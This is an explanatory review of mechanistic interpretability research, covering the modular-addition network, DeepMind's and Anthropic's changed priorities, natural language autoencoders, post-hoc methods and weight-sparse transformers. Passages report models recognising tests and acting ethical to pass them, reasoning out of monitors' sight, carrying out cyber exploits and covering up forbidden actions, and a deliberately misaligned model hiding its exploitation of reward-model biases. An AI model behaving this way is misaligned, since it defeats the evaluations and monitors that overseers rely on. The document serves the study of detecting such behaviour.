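*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes how reverse engineering is supposed to proceed. Researchers divide the network into parts, describe what the parts do and how they interact, and then check whether the description is right. The paper's co-authors come from many of the organisations active in the field. Two of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, have since announced that their teams are pursuing other priorities.

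The first step, dividing a network into parts that help explain it, is hard. Sharkey and colleagues consider the network's existing parts (neurons, attention heads and layers) poor units for an explanation, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and a single task may be spread over several heads or layers. SAEs are an attempt to find better units. If Cammarata's recent findings on neurons hold up, neurons may be more useful for explanation than most researchers thought.

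To describe a part, researchers need to know both what makes it active and what its activity does to the rest of the network. They often start with the inputs that activate it most strongly, but the same inputs can fit more than one description. For example, a unit that is active on French text might make the model more likely to output French words, or it might indicate to later layers that the author has switched languages and is probably quoting someone. Researchers can distinguish between these only by examining the unit's effects on later layers.

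The third step is to test this description as a hypothesis by predicting what the part will do on new inputs or what will change when researchers disable it. If the predictions fail, the description may be wrong, or the researchers may have divided the network in the wrong places and have to start again.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering from work in the opposite direction, which starts with a concept and looks for the parts of the network that represent it. The probes for evaluation awareness are of this second kind, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Reverse engineering could in principle find a harmful mechanism that nobody had thought to look for, which is a large part of its appeal for safety.

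### Addition on a clock face

One of the most complete successes of this procedure came from a very small network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches the modulus, as hours do on a clock. In the network's task, 100 + 20 = 7, because 120 − 113 = 7.

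Nobody told the network how to add. When the researchers took it apart, they found that it treats numbers as angles and combines the angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

An ordinary clock shows how this gives the sum. Each hour is 30 degrees.

1. Turn the numbers into angles and take their cosines and sines. Nine o'clock is 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. Five hours is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
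2. Put these into the identities. The cosine of the combined angle is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.
3. Compare the result with every possible answer. The score of an answer at angle *z* is cos(*x* + *y*) cos *z* + sin(*x* + *y*) sin *z*, which equals cos(*x* + *y* − *z*). Two o'clock is 60°, with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87, so its score is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the highest possible. Three o'clock scores 0.87, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

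The two angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°. Sines and cosines repeat after every full turn, so the procedure never has to subtract 12.

With 113 positions on the dial there is a difficulty, because neighbouring numbers are only about 3.2 degrees apart. The right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.998, so a small error in the arithmetic could make the network choose the wrong one. The trained network gets around this by using several dials at once. On a dial with frequency *k*, each step from one number to the next moves the hand *k* places instead of one. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed relied on five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the score of an answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* was roughly a weighted total over them:

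score(*c*) ≈ sum over *k* of *w*(*k*) × cos(360° × *k* × (*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

Suppose for simplicity that all the weights *w* are 1. The right answer then scores 1 on every dial, for a total of 5. An answer that is off by one scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of −1.97. Some other wrong answers score higher because they land near the right place on several dials, but none of the 112 scores above 2.6. The five dials together therefore separate the right answer from every wrong one by at least 2.4, although each dial alone distinguishes them poorly.

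The steps correspond to parts of the network. The table that converts each input number into a list of activations supplies the sines and cosines. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine them, and the final step computes the scores. Many neurons together approximate the products that the identities require, since the neurons cannot multiply two numbers exactly.

### How the researchers checked it

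Nanda and colleagues tested the account in several parts of the network, because numbers that look like sines and cosines could have been a coincidence or a side effect. Almost all of the structure in the table that converts the inputs lay in a few frequencies. About 85% of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer closely followed simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The formula for the scores accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's real scores across all inputs and possible answers.

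The researchers also found that the network made larger errors when they removed one of the five frequencies from the scores, and did slightly better when they removed all the others. This is good evidence that the network relies on the five frequencies and that the rest is mostly noise. Because the researchers compared intermediate steps as well as outputs, their account is a strong candidate for explanatory faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite it as an example of a network learning a genuine algorithm.

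The analysis also explained a sudden improvement during training, a phenomenon called grokking. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got these right but did badly on the others, and only after thousands more passes over the same examples did it suddenly learn to add pairs it had never seen. Little seemed to change in between. But by tracking how much the network depended on the five frequencies, the researchers found that the trigonometric method had been developing gradually while the network still relied on memory. The last stage, when the improvement became visible, began when training removed the memorised answers.

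This is close to what Elhage and colleagues had hoped for, a way to notice a change inside a model before the change shows in the model's behaviour. But the researchers knew which frequencies to track only because they had first studied the finished network.

The network has fewer than a quarter of a million parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion, more than 700,000 times as many. The difference in the tasks may matter more than the difference in size. Modular addition has one right answer, and mathematicians have known its structure for centuries, so the researchers could recognise the trigonometry in the network. They could also run the network on every possible input. Nobody can list every possible conversation with a language model, and for most of what the model does, such as deciding whether a request is dangerous, researchers have no known algorithm to look for.

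### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, announced in December 2025 that the team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they were disappointed with progress toward that goal, both their own and others'. Robert Wiblin puts Nanda's view more bluntly in the introduction to an interview, saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

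The team lists several obstacles, including superposition, especially if networks spread a single feature across several layers. Models now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns, so researchers have far more to reverse engineer than one pass through the network. The team also sees no sign that the approximation error of SAEs is going away. Another obstacle is self-repair. When researchers disable a component to learn what it does, later components may compensate, which makes the disabled component look less important than it was. The modular-addition network was small enough for its researchers to avoid most of these problems.

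The other half of the argument is that models have become more interesting. Some now recognise tests or scheme in ways that researchers can study, which earlier models did not. The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness before the model's release, the rate was about 8%.

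According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the steering vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without any reverse engineering. The researchers had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening in the model. The DeepMind team concludes that partial understanding can be enough to make a difference to safety, and that researchers should try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail.

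To avoid fooling themselves, they choose a concrete safety goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and then a proxy task. The proxy task is a related problem that they can attempt on today's models, with a result they can measure. They limit exploratory work, ideally to two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that can confirm what they think they have found. They believe they would have changed course on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) much sooner if they had worked this way in 2024.

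The team says this is no longer mechanistic interpretability, but that the question does not matter much. The work would still qualify in Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow cultural sense, since the same people are doing it. The change is more significant for the older distinctions. Complete reverse engineering answers Lipton's first question, how the model works. Using a steering vector to find out how a model would behave if it did not recognise a test seems closer to answering Lipton's second question, what else the model can tell us.

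### Anthropic's change of focus

A year later Anthropic's team made a similar announcement. Its main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, which is in effect the procedure Sharkey and colleagues describe. Amodei had compared this goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

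One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey gives more attention to how urgently Anthropic needs the results. Developers currently supervise models largely by reading their outputs and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. This works less well if the model can reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that examine a model's activations directly.

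Claude and other AI systems have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such incidents, developers and the public want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation prompted the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and the team has recently put a lot of work into them.

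*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that fits the new priorities. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. If the reconstruction is good, the words must carry much of the activation's information. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool turned up cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

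A person can read such a description in seconds, which nobody can do with a circuit diagram of a large model. But it does not meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's causal-mechanistic condition, because it describes what an activation seems to contain but not the steps by which the model produced and used it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey's team finds translation into text tractable and has built monitors on such tools. Anthropic already uses these monitors, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

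DeepMind's argument depends heavily on how little the ambitious work had achieved, while most of Anthropic's is about problems that its models are causing now. The DeepMind team wants results within about ten years and particularly values work that would be useful in two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives that soon. Anthropic's horizon is much shorter. Anyone who expects slower AI progress than either team does has less reason to follow them.

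### The case for carrying on

Ambitious reverse engineering continues. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, and names Olah and Sharkey among them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls the ambitious programme "one bet among several" and accepts that it might succeed with more time and money. It does not ask these researchers to stop, but in the team's opinion the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more on practical problems.

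In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. A third, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable". The example of Newton and Darwin is weaker than it looks, because people remember the curious scientists who succeeded. Still, the pragmatic approach's two-week limit will end some projects that needed two years.

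A method can do well on a proxy task and still fail at the real goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that admit to themselves that they are lying. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own proxies. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, objects that this does not tell them how to notice when a proxy has stopped tracking the real goal.

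Elhage and colleagues wanted to anticipate problems as well as explain known ones, and anticipating problems remains a strong reason to understand mechanisms. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should be judged by whether it predicts behaviour in new situations, and suggests asking whether we learn more from it than from reading the prompt. The post proposes testing explanations on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. The account of the modular-addition network would do well on an equivalent test, since it predicts how the network will respond to pairs outside its training set. A steering vector comes with no such account, so researchers have to test whether it works on the next model.

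The best argument for completeness may come from Nanda's own doubts about it. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda worries that researchers who know some of what a neuron does can hardly guarantee that they know all of it. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. Partial methods can reveal that something is wrong, as they did when steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour from 0% to 8%. But the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so researchers cannot tell from the 8% how much misbehaviour was still hidden. An examiner may need only one good clue to find a problem, but ruling problems out requires knowing that the explanation leaves out nothing important. Nanda no longer sees a path to an explanation that complete,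 and the pragmatic programme does not offer a replacement for it.

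## Post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability

Researchers who classify interpretability methods disagree about where mechanistic interpretability belongs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka put it under post-hoc methods. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives it its own category, alongside inherently interpretable models such as decision trees and post-hoc tools such as SHAP. The post-hoc methods in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey from April 2026, include SAEs, probes, and experiments in which researchers alter a network's components and observe the output. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) contrasts mechanistic with post-hoc interpretability and describes basic decision trees as highly mechanistically interpretable, although they are a textbook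 example of an intrinsic model.

### Three questions in one label

Much of the disagreement goes away once the label "post-hoc" is split into three questions:

- **Timing:** does the explanation come from how someone built the model, or from studying the model after training?
- **Mechanism:** does it describe the steps by which the model gets from input to output?
- **Surrogate:** does a simpler model, fitted to imitate the original or part of it, stand in for the original?

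Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's classification works for sorting methods by timing, since researchers reverse engineer a network after its training. Kadem and Zheng sort methods by mechanism. They class pictures of an attention head's weights as post-hoc because, although the pictures show which words the head draws on, very different weights can lead to the same prediction. If researchers disable the head and measure what changes, Kadem and Zheng call the work mechanistic. They add that the categories overlap and the same technique can fall under either, depending on its use.

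The April survey criticizes post-hoc methods, mainly surrogates, for relying on approximations instead of the model's own computation. It also counts experiments that disable an attention head as post-hoc, apparently because they come after training, although they involve no approximation. The survey uses a third criterion for intrinsic interpretability, which requires the parts people can interpret to lie on the model's computation path, so that changing them changes the output. Induction heads meet this criterion, even though nobody designed them and researchers found them only afterwards.

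| Method or model | When does the explanation arise? | Does it describe the mechanism? | Does a surrogate stand in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow decision tree | In training; the tree is the explanation | Yes, every step | No |
| LIME | After training | No, only how outputs near one case depend on the input | Yes, for the whole model near that case |
| Linear probe | After training | No, only what information the activations contain | No; it predicts a property and does not imitate the model |
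| Induction-head circuit | After training | Yes, for one behaviour | No; the heads belong to the model |
| SAE | After training | In part; it lists active features but not how the model computes or uses them | Yes, for the activations at one point in the network |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Both; training keeps the circuits small, and researchers trace them afterwards | Yes, for the tasks they have traced | No, unless researchers use it to explain another model |

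Four of the rows describe explanations produced after training, but no two of them have the same answers to both of the other questions. A reader who knows only that an explanation was produced after training therefore knows very little about what kind it is.

### What LIME and an SAE approximate

LIME comes from XAI and the SAE from mechanistic interpretability, but the two have similar mathematics. In both cases, fitting means minimising a cost with one part for inaccuracy and one for complexity. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, where the cost of a candidate explanation *g* is

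sum over altered copies *z* of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

For an SAE, in the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the cost for an activation *x* is

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α × (*c*(1) + *c*(2) + … + *c*(*m*))

In the LIME formula, *f*(*z*) is the model's output for *z*, an altered copy of the input. The explanation *g* is usually a weighted sum of a few yes-or-no properties of the input. The factor π(*z*) gives less weight to copies that differ more from the original input, and Ω(*g*) penalises complicated explanations. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of properties.

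In the SAE formula, *x* is the list of activations at one point in the network. The coefficient *c*(*i*) is the strength of feature *i*, and the reconstruction *x̂* is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty for using features. LIME approximates the outputs of the whole model around a single case, while an SAE approximates the activations at that one point across a large body of text.

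LIME can miss a rule about a combination of features because its sum of separate weights cannot express one. Suppose the bank's loan network gives a 90% chance of refusal to applicants who have both large debts and a missed payment, and 10% to everyone else. An applicant with both problems has four possible copies: one with both problems, one with only the debts, one with only the missed payment, and one with neither. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives each problem a weight of 40 percentage points. The applicant would conclude that paying off the debts lowers the risk of refusal by 40 points, but it actually lowers the risk by 80, and dealing with the missed payment as well makes no further difference.

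Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME may be unable to give a faithful explanation when a model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. Researchers can estimate the error by comparing the explanation's predictions with the model's on altered copies of that case. But this error measures only agreement on outputs, so even an error of zero would not show how the model produced them.

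Training an SAE to minimize its loss encourages it to omit faint features. Suppose an activation consists of 3 units of a "wheel" direction and 0.2 units of a direction at right angles to it, and the sparsity penalty's weight α is 0.5. Leaving out the faint direction adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss, while including it in full would add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The solution with the lowest loss omits it and records the wheel as 2.75 instead of 3. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a newer version that penalizes the number of active features instead of their strength. This penalty no longer shrinks the wheel's recorded strength, but including a faint feature can still add more to the loss than it removes.

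Features that account for little of a model's activations can still affect its predictions. He et al. measured how much of the variation in the activations their SAEs reproduced, and how much worse the model predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Allowing more features to be active at once had little effect on how much variation the SAEs reproduced, but it generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions.

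A larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not solve the problem. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what SAEs left unexplained in models from Google and Meta. They could predict about half of the error from the original activation with a linear formula, and this part probably includes features that a larger SAE would learn. The rest does not seem to consist of such features. In the middle layers they examined most closely, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew by several orders of magnitude, and a new SAE trained on it produced less interpretable features. Larger SAEs also mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones. An examiner who finds no sign of deception among an SAE's features therefore cannot assume that a larger SAE would reveal anything the smaller one missed.

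### Does post-hoc mean unreliable?

These errors suggest an argument against using mechanistic interpretability for safety at all:

1. Mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc.
2. Post-hoc explanations are unreliable.
3. Therefore mechanistic interpretability cannot support claims about safety.

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for the second step in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its users cannot tell which cases those are.

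Rudin argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of using it too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS might use only those and still produce scores that a model using race can imitate.

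But Rudin defines an explanation as "a separate model" that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. The second step of the argument is therefore about surrogates, and the first is true only about timing. Researchers identify an induction-head circuit after training, but the circuit consists of the network's own parts, so the objection does not apply to it. The objection does apply to SAEs and to anything researchers build from SAE features, such as attribution graphs.

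A description of a circuit can leave out detail without being false, so it isn't necessarily wrong just because it simplifies the model. For example, it is true that the second head in the induction circuit copies the token it has found, even though that sentence contains none of the weights. Rudin separately criticises explanations that leave out too much, such as a pair of saliency maps that look almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". A circuit supplies the steps that such maps leave out, but only for one behaviour.

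Mechanistic researchers usually reply that they can test an explanation by causal intervention, even when the idea came from a surrogate. Cunningham and colleagues took sentences like one in which Alice gives a snack to Bob, and edited the network's activations along a few features from an SAE, which is a separate model. The edits moved the original network's predictions towards those for a sentence with Vanessa in Bob's place, and took fewer changes than a standard statistical method needed.

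Interventions can also mislead, since redundancy and self-repair can make an important head look unimportant. Kadem and Zheng cite a study that disabled the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed very little. Some of those heads may do little, while others may have had a backup. According to the April survey, such results are so fine-grained that researchers struggle to combine them into an account of a model's overall behaviour. A large effect is good evidence that a component matters, but if researchers disable a suspected deception circuit and nothing changes, they have not shown that the circuit is harmless.

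The last step of the argument also has a problem, because unreliable tools can still find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME gave high weights to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers could check this against the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of examples, 99% of them atheist posts. Because the fault was easy to confirm, it did not matter that LIME was only an approximation. Rudin's 10% matters more when the goal is to rule faults out.

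### Activations turned into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a harder case, because their output reads like a report of what a model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the copy of the model that describes activations the verbaliser, and the copy that rebuilds them from the text the reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation from the model under study, the target, in place of a word in its prompt. Training reduces

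average of ‖*h* − *R*(text)‖²

where *h* is the activation and *R*(text) is the reconstruction. This is the first part of the SAE cost, with a few paragraphs of text in place of a list of features. The training goes as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would need to keep track of to continue them. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn the summaries back into activations.
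2. The verbaliser then writes its own descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor tries to recover each activation from the text.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Meanwhile the reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way.

The reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations after the first stage and 60–80% in the finished NLAs. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. The readable style therefore depends heavily on Claude's guesses about what a language model might be computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

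The results can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it switched languages. So the researchers looked for faulty training examples, and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

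The researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one test, the model was completing a couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned the rabbit in advance. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, so the description had captured something the model used.

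### An audit for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help to uncover a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training documents included a made-up Oxford study of 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use various tools. The agent succeeded only if it explained the model's quirks by finding that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them.

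Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not help. They had features for particular quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive that connected them. An NLA also helped auditors who could search all the training data. But when auditors could search only the pretraining documents, which included the fake study, searching alone worked well and an NLA added nothing.

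The gain is real but has several caveats. The NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already encoded information from the fake study. Its descriptions may have come partly from that knowledge and not only from the activation. They are still useful to an auditor, but less reliable as measurements of the activation. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought an earlier version had undervalued. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose. Even in the best case, about 85% of the audits missed a motive that was there.

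### Plausible text and invented details

Lipton warned in 2016 that explanations can be plausible but misleading, and the errors of NLAs fit that description. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. When describing the rabbit couplet, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Most of the false claims are at least related to the subject, so a reader who has not seen the original text would find them easy to believe.

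The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy for checking single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than specific details, and give more weight to a claim if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

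The researchers derived these rules from claims about the input text, which can be checked against the text itself, but there is no similar check for claims about what the model believes or intends. It is an open question whether the rules apply to those claims, since an NLA that systematically misread a certain kind of activation could repeat the same mistake at every token. They also call the verbaliser "non-mechanistic" and worry that it could infer things the activation does not contain. A probe or an SAE is too simple to do much of that.

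For evaluation awareness, the researchers looked for indirect evidence. The NLA's descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, signs of awareness became rarer or stayed the same. These checks are sensible and support using NLAs to compare one test with another, but they do not show that any particular sentence about the model's awareness is true. Lipton's admissions officers also gave reasons that sounded right, but they lacked independent evidence like the mistranslated training examples.

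### Models built to be interpretable

Rudin recommends avoiding these problems by using models that people can understand from the start. She calls it a myth, though one many researchers believe, that this must reduce accuracy, especially for tabular data with meaningful features. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that many interesting problems are beyond such models, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology leads to the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* argues that so-called interpretable models also need explaining, and that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition. A bank could reasonably follow Rudin's advice for its loans, but the advice is less help to a chatbot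 developer, because no one knows a short set of rules for writing English.

The alternative is to keep the neural network but restrict its structure. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes several ways to do this. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of human-chosen concepts, then bases its answer on those concepts alone. It loses accuracy if the concepts leave out something important. Some versions therefore add a side channel that carries other information past the concepts, and the survey still counts these versions as intrinsic. This is a serious gap for safety, because harmful computation could pass through the side channel while the concepts look harmless. Another design, codebook features, makes a model build its activations from a few entries in a learned codebook. An SAE only approximates a model's activations this way, whereas a model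 with codebook features computes with the combination itself. Researchers have so far tested this design only on fairly small language models.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and restricted their connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron is less able to mix unrelated concepts. The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the network fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

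In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

1. At the opening mark, an early layer computes two numbers. One indicates that there is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark, and copies the second number to the current position.
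3. The sign of the copied number determines which mark the model predicts.

When Gao and colleagues kept only the circuit, the model could still do the task, and when they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. A safety examiner would like to make this kind of prediction about untested inputs and about models that have not been reverse-engineered.

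The researchers hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day's work. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), suggests that the clarity extends beyond these examples. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not the case in dense models.

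Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of the same capability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. It is odd, then, that the April survey cites their work among designs that retain competitive performance at scale.

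To learn about dense models despite this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. They changed the activation that distinguishes single from double quotation marks in the sparse model, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. A sparse model used this way is a surrogate, so Rudin's objection applies again, because the two models may match on ordinary code and differ on the unusual inputs that matter for safety. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on a few important subjects, such as deception, which would at least focus the imitation on the behavior an examiner most needs to understand.

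Krueger (2022) made a self-described "handwavy" argument against mechanistic interpretability in *Cars and Elephants*, and later restated it as a contrast between reverse engineering and engineering. Researchers can try to understand powerful systems that nobody understands, or try to make systems they already understand more powerful. Krueger thinks they could do both, but suspects they would face the same difficulty either way, because people can only follow so much complexity. Weight-sparse transformers combine the two approaches, since researchers engineer the sparsity and then have to reverse engineer the circuits. Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviour in more capable models would produce enormous circuits, and admit that such behaviour may have no simple description. A circuit like this could be too large for anyone to follow even if every connection in it were clear, as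 Lipton said of large decision trees.

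## Lipton's three levels of transparency applied to language models

Lipton's first level of transparency, simulatability, is being able to follow a whole model. The second, decomposability, is being able to understand each of its parts. The third, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training algorithm that produced the model. Lipton notes that humans have none of the three.

### Stepping through the whole model

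A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. If the bank replaced its loan network with a decision tree that has five nodes, each a yes-or-no question, a clerk could work through an application in under a minute, making at most five comparisons.

The same exercise for a language model with 100 billion parameters goes like this:

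1. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes about 200 billion operations.
2. A year has about 31.6 million seconds. At one operation a second, a single token takes more than 6,300 years.
3. An answer of 500 tokens takes more than three million years.

Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is so limited that the disagreement can span only several orders of magnitude. Computing one token by hand would exceed even a very generous limit. A person who did one operation a second for 2,000 hours a year would complete 288 million operations in a 40-year career, and one token would take about 700 such careers.

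Lipton also suggests that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a prediction. A decision tree with 1,023 questions in ten full levels is too big to keep in mind, but each prediction needs only ten comparisons. Ordinary transformers have no such gap between size and work, but mixture-of-experts models do, because they send each token through only a few of their many blocks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. At two seconds per parameter, a person would still need about 190 years to work through one token.

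It is unclear whether simulating a compressed description of a model would count as simulating the model. The modular-addition network is a good test case. Working through its arithmetic by hand would take days, but a person with the trigonometric account and a table of cosines could finish in an afternoon, computing five terms for each of the 113 possible answers, or 565 in all.

Simulating a model from a compressed description doesn't count by Lipton's wording, because the person has to step through the model's own calculations with its own parameters. But that literal standard is not much use for a language model. Someone who completed all 200 billion operations would have the next token and still not know why the model produced it. Lipton's stricter phrase is that a person can "contemplate the entire model at once", and for a large network only a description could make that possible.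 Anyone who reads the five-question tree can see that it has no branch for applications that look like tests. A compressed description of a language model would give a safety examiner the same assurance if it matched the model's steps and left out nothing that mattered, though the second condition is much harder to meet.

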